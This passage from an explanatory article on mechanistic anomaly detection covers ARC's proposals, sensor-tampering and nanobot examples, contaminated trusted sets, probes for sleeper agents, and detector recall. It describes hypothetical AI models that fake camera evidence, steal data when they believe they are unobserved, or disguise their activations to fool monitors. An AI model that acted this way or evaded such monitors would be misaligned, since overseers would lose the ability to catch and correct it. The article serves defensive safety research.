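Christiano replied that this need not matter. Suppose that on every trusted example the model chooses between telling the truth and turning on its developers, and always tells the truth. A partial explanation can replace that choice with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything on the trusted set, but it can't account for a lie. ARC's test flags the model if any partial explanation covers the trusted set but not the new case, even if a broader one covers both.

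This answers half of the criticism well. The test effectively uses the narrowest definition the trusted set allows, so a broad motive can't hide the betrayal as long as the explanation also describes how the model decides that honesty is to its advantage. But the narrowest definition also produces the most false alarms, which makes the other half of the criticism more serious.

Ramana Kumar had a different worry, that a network's internal concepts may match human ones only on the trusted set. Its counterpart of "the diamond is still there" could be a group of circuits that keeps working as usual after a theft, so the normal explanation would still hold. Christiano gave much the same reply about partial explanations and asked for a concrete example, which he had been unable to construct.

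Kumar then objected that the approach can't be falsified. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies, but the proposal seems to define "knowing" as the failure of that explanation. Christiano disagreed, saying that one can look for a model that plainly carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no explanation separates this from its normal behaviour. He added that if ARC ever has a working method, researchers can test it on backdoors and real cases of tampering.

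Behind these replies is a conjecture that whenever a computation can reach the same result by two clearly different mechanisms, some efficient algorithm can tell which one it used. Christiano's example is a test for prime numbers, which checks whether

$$x^n \equiv x \pmod n$$

Every prime $n$ passes the Fermat primality test for every $x$. Rare composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), also pass for every $x$, but they do so for a different reason, and a small change to the test exposes them. Christiano knew of no counterexample to the conjecture, but he had no general argument for it.

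Charlie Steiner asked who would check the detector. If recognising a treacherous decision takes a second AI, that AI might be deceived or deceptive too. Christiano answers that the detector should search for explanations that a simple procedure can verify, so nobody has to trust the searcher. That would remove the need for another trusted AI, but it only works with a formal kind of explanation that ARC still lacks. A detector built from a second trained network could still be deceived or deceptive.

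Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was to "just get nothing", but he expected that if the approach worked at all, it would probably solve several problems together.

### Nanobots

The narrow definition produces more false alarms the more often honest work differs from the trusted examples. Suppose that no trusted example involved nanobots. A robber now sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to see how a definition of "the usual reason" could include this battle and still exclude tampering with the cameras. A milder change, such as a robber with an unfamiliar drill, might also cause a false alarm. Without a working algorithm, nobody can say how unusual an honest event would have to be to raise a flag.

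Xu hoped that a model would count as doing the same thing if it applied a familiar method to new material, such as adding larger numbers than any in training. A journalist AI, for example, could report an unexpected coup the way it reports other news. Filan asked about an AI that serves as that country's military command and has to decide how to respond to the coup. He argued that if "the same reasoning" is defined broadly enough to cover this case, it also covers waiting for a chance to take over.

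### A trusted model as the definition of normal

A simpler problem, known as safe distillation, defines an anomaly precisely. The developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to find these cases in about the time the fast model takes, so it can't run the slow one.

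This might be possible in principle, since a fast model that usually gives the right answers must contain most of what is needed to predict them. But a clear definition doesn't provide a method. In chess, for example, a slow model that searches every line of play to the end often agrees with a fast network that picks strong moves almost at once. To catch the network deliberately playing a bad move, one might look for parts of it that correspond to parts of the search, but it probably has none. The problem is harder if the slow model can search the web or consult people, because its agreement with the fast model then depends partly on facts about the web and those people, which an analysis of the fast model's weights may not reveal.

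*MAD Agenda*, an online research plan, lists the reverse approach of making a simpler model with similar average performance, in the hope that it doesn't copy the original's behaviour on anomalous inputs. Inputs on which the two models disagree could then be flagged. But a simpler model also makes more ordinary mistakes. If it differed from the original on 2% of ordinary inputs, a million such inputs would produce 20,000 false flags. The simpler model might also learn to deceive in the same situations as the original.

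### Tampering that falls apart when half done

Another idea for separating tampering from honest surprises is that tampering may produce contradictory evidence when only part of it is carried out. If an AI protects the diamond honestly and someone deletes half of its actions, the robber may succeed, and then every camera shows an empty vault. If the AI instead fakes the images from two cameras, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. The detector would therefore use a model to predict the camera images that various parts of the plan would produce, and raise a flag if any part led to contradictory images.

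The nanobot battle might pass this test, since half a battle leaves the diamond either safe or stolen. But the test has several weaknesses:

- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets, so the detector would need an efficient way to search them.
- The AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting the one action that hires them removes all of the tampering, and no contradiction appears.
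- A robber might also tamper with the cameras. If an honest AI defends both, deleting half of its actions leaves one undefended, the pictures disagree, and the detector flags the defence.

A possible answer to the second weakness is to delete steps of the explanation, such as the hired people reaching one of the cameras, instead of deleting actions. But an explanation of honest success also contains steps such as "gravity stays constant", and it is unclear what picture would result from deleting that one. The third weakness has no known solution.

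Researchers can try crude versions of the idea without a theory of explanations. They can delete parts of a plan at random, or add noise to a model's activations, and look for signs of deception in the results. These experiments seem worth doing, but they address only betrayals that the AI tries to hide, since an AI that has already taken control no longer needs the cameras to show a diamond.

### A trusted set that contains small betrayals

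Christiano's argument relies on the model never having deceived anyone on the trusted set. People choose that set by looking at behaviour, so it can contain any subversion they missed. For example, a coding model might leave a subtle weakness in one program out of thousands. A later, larger betrayal might then use a mechanism that the detector has already learned as normal.

The effect of subversion among the trusted cases depends on the detector. ARC's test allows an explanation to omit reasons that account for less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. Suppose there are a million trusted cases, all of equal weight, and $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, or 100 cases. If the model subverted 50 of them, an explanation can leave subversion out, and the test still flags the betrayal. If it subverted 500, every sufficient explanation includes subversion, and the test doesn't flag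 the betrayal. Raising $\varepsilon$ to one in 1,000 would make the test flag it again, but would also cause more false alarms.

A nearest-neighbour detector can fail with much less contamination. If it uses the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example, five earlier subversions with similar activations are enough to make a betrayal look normal, however large the trusted set is. Mahalanobis distance is more robust to rare contamination. If subversion shifts the activations by ten standard deviations in one direction and makes up 0.1% of the trusted set, the distance in that direction falls only from 10 to 9.5. At 5%, it falls to about 4.0.

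Filan's interview includes one suggestion for getting a clean set. A network with random weights can't carry out a coherent plan to hack sensors, so if the diamond appears on camera, it must really be there. One could then ask whether a more capable version of the model gets the same result for the same reason. Xu said he didn't quite know how this would work. The two versions would differ in almost everything they do, so many of the differences would be harmless.

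Another option is to ignore motives and ask only why the model predicts certain measurements. If people can verify that nobody tampered with the sensors in the trusted cases, the trusted set is clean for this purpose even if the model was scheming throughout. The narrower question is also easier to answer. But as with the half-deleted plans, this approach covers only betrayals that leave the measurements looking good.

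### A model that misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching

Suppose a coding assistant copies private data to an outside server, but only when it believes nobody will review the session. It saw signs of logging and review in every trusted session, but now it is working on a machine where logging appears to be off.

A detector that scores the input can flag sessions where the model seems to be unobserved only if the signs of this appear in the text, are missing from the trusted set, and are large enough to affect the score. A single configuration line in a long session may be too small. Even if it is large enough, the detector flags the setting regardless of what the model does in it. Suppose that logging appears to be off in 10,000 sessions out of a million, and that the model steals data in ten of those 10,000. A detector that recognises the setting perfectly would flag all 10,000,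 and only one flag in a thousand would be a theft.

Developers could stage sessions that look unobserved and secretly monitor them. If the model is fooled, they see it misbehave directly and don't need an anomaly detector. If it recognises the test and behaves well, and developers then add these sessions to the trusted set, the input detector will treat unlogged machines as normal, which removes the only signal it had.

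A detector that reads activations can flag a model that believes nobody is watching only if that belief shows up at the layer and word where the detector measures, and only if it was nearly constant across the trusted set. Suppose the belief shifts the earlier model's 4,000 uncorrelated activations by 2 units in one direction. If the trusted examples vary by only 0.1 in that direction, the shift is 20 standard deviations, and a Mahalanobis detector catches about 97% of such sessions at a 1% false positive rate. If they vary by 1, because the model was sometimes unsure whether anyone was watching, the shift is 2 standard deviations and the detector catches about 1%, no better than flagging sessions at random.

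Even the better of these detectors would flag an honest assistant that noticed the missing logs and kept working. The model might also learn to disguise its activations from such detectors, as Keenan and colleagues point out.

A mechanism detector could, in theory, tell the two assistants apart. In the formula for the model's answer, $d(x)$ is now 1 whenever the treacherous assistant believes nobody is watching. An explanation with $d$ fixed at 0 still accounts for the honest assistant's actions, because they don't depend on being watched, but it fails for the treacherous assistant. To use such a detector, developers would need an explanation detailed enough to include the check for observers as a separate step, and a trusted set on which the check almost always gave the same result.

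Functional attribution doesn't require anyone to write down an explanation, but it works only if treacherous behaviour depends on different weights from normal work. The backdoors it detected well were separate behaviours that researchers had trained in. A scheming model might use the same planning and knowledge of code for both honest work and theft, so its losses on the two could rise and fall together when the weights change. No experiment has tested this on a model whose scheming wasn't deliberately trained in.

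### Probes that know what to look for

A supervised probe is trained to detect one specific thing rather than anomalies in general. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors that made them behave dangerously when given a trigger. These behaviours included writing vulnerable code and insulting the user.

The probes required surprisingly little supervision. The researchers didn't train them on examples of the model misbehaving. They used generic pairs of short texts, such as one where the assistant answers yes to the question of whether it is doing something dangerous, and one where it answers no. With $\phi_{\text{yes}}$ and $\phi_{\text{no}}$ for the average activations on the two kinds of text, the simplest probe of this type scores a new input by

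$$s_{\text{probe}}(x) = (\phi_{\text{yes}}-\phi_{\text{no}})^\top\,\phi(x)$$

A high score means the activations lie towards the "yes" side. Anthropic reported that probes based on the same pairs performed well across several base models, triggers, training methods and dangerous behaviours. Its explanation was that a very prominent direction in these models' activations represents whether a prompt will make them misbehave.

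Even a rough idea of the direction helps a lot. In the earlier example, where the anomaly shifts 4,000 activations by 6.3 in one direction, Mahalanobis distance has a recall of about 3% at a 1% false positive rate. A probe that points 60 degrees away from the true direction measures a shift of 3.15, which raises recall to about 80%. A probe in a random direction would typically measure a shift of only about 0.1.

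The probe would also not react to Swahili or new calendar years, unless they happened to shift the activations in its direction. Its weakness is that someone has to guess the right question. A scheming model that considers its plan justified may not represent it as dangerous. Anthropic left open whether deception that arises naturally would be as easy to detect as trained sleeper agents, whose prominent direction could be a product of how researchers made them.

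Later work on monitors supports using whatever is known about the behaviour they are meant to detect. In the MOOD benchmark, training a guard model on other kinds of failure improved its recall on scheming far more than adding anomaly detectors did. However, Duan found that fine-tuning the monitored model can make probes less accurate, so they need maintenance.

A probe that works well on one model may still fail on a model that has learned to defeat it. In a 2026 account of its work, the Alignment Research Center argues that probes can be made robust to an adversary only by watching all of training and recording new structure as it forms, because the finished network might be obfuscated.

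Probes and anomaly detectors could still complement each other. A probe for danger would miss a betrayal that the model doesn't represent as dangerous, but an anomaly detector might catch it if the activations are unusual in some other way. The probe can also catch deception that the detector misses because a contaminated trusted set has made it look normal. A developer who can run only one of them on every conversation would do better to start with the probe.

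### When a mistake can be corrected, and when it can't

An unexplained flag is useful if people have time to investigate it. Xu described a routine in which the detector permits every mechanism seen in training and flags everything else. People inspect each flagged case. If it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the permitted list, and if it is a betrayal, they retrain the model to avoid it. This works as long as the world doesn't change too quickly and the AI seldom has to do things that people can't understand.

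Developers may also have an evaluation they trust, such as a long review by experts, that is too slow to use on every action. They can reserve it for flagged actions and train the model on the verdicts. If the model learns quickly, a few corrections might be enough to stop it from attempting treachery.

Retraining could instead select for models that don't set off the detector. Developers aren't directly rewarding a low anomaly score, because the verdicts come from the slow evaluation. But they correct only the betrayals that the detector flags, so the ones it misses remain. They would need to send some unflagged cases to the slow evaluation too to find out whether this is happening.

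Suppose that a model attempts ten betrayals, and the detector catches each with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The probability that it catches at least one is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

A detector with 50% recall is valuable against ten attempts if each success does only minor damage, because one catch is enough to reveal the problem. But if a single success would be catastrophic, it has to catch all ten, and the probability of that is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Even with 99% recall, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is nearly 10%. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* likewise recommends current methods only for low-stakes uses.

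The lack of an explanation is also more dangerous when the stakes are high. In Xu's example, a meteor is on course to hit the Earth. A good AI does something unprecedented to deflect it, while a treacherous one uses the distraction to start a rebellion. An anomaly detector would flag both. If people can't tell which is happening, either stopping the action or letting it proceed could be fatal. A rule that treats every flag as a sign of hostility would disable a good AI when people need it most.

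For such cases, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to use a network's structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without having seen a single example, and to train the network until that estimate is acceptably small. Developers could then decide whether to stop during training, when stopping causes little disruption, instead of depending on a detector to flag a betrayal as it happens. The plan would require an understanding of the structure of trained networks that ARC doesn't yet have.
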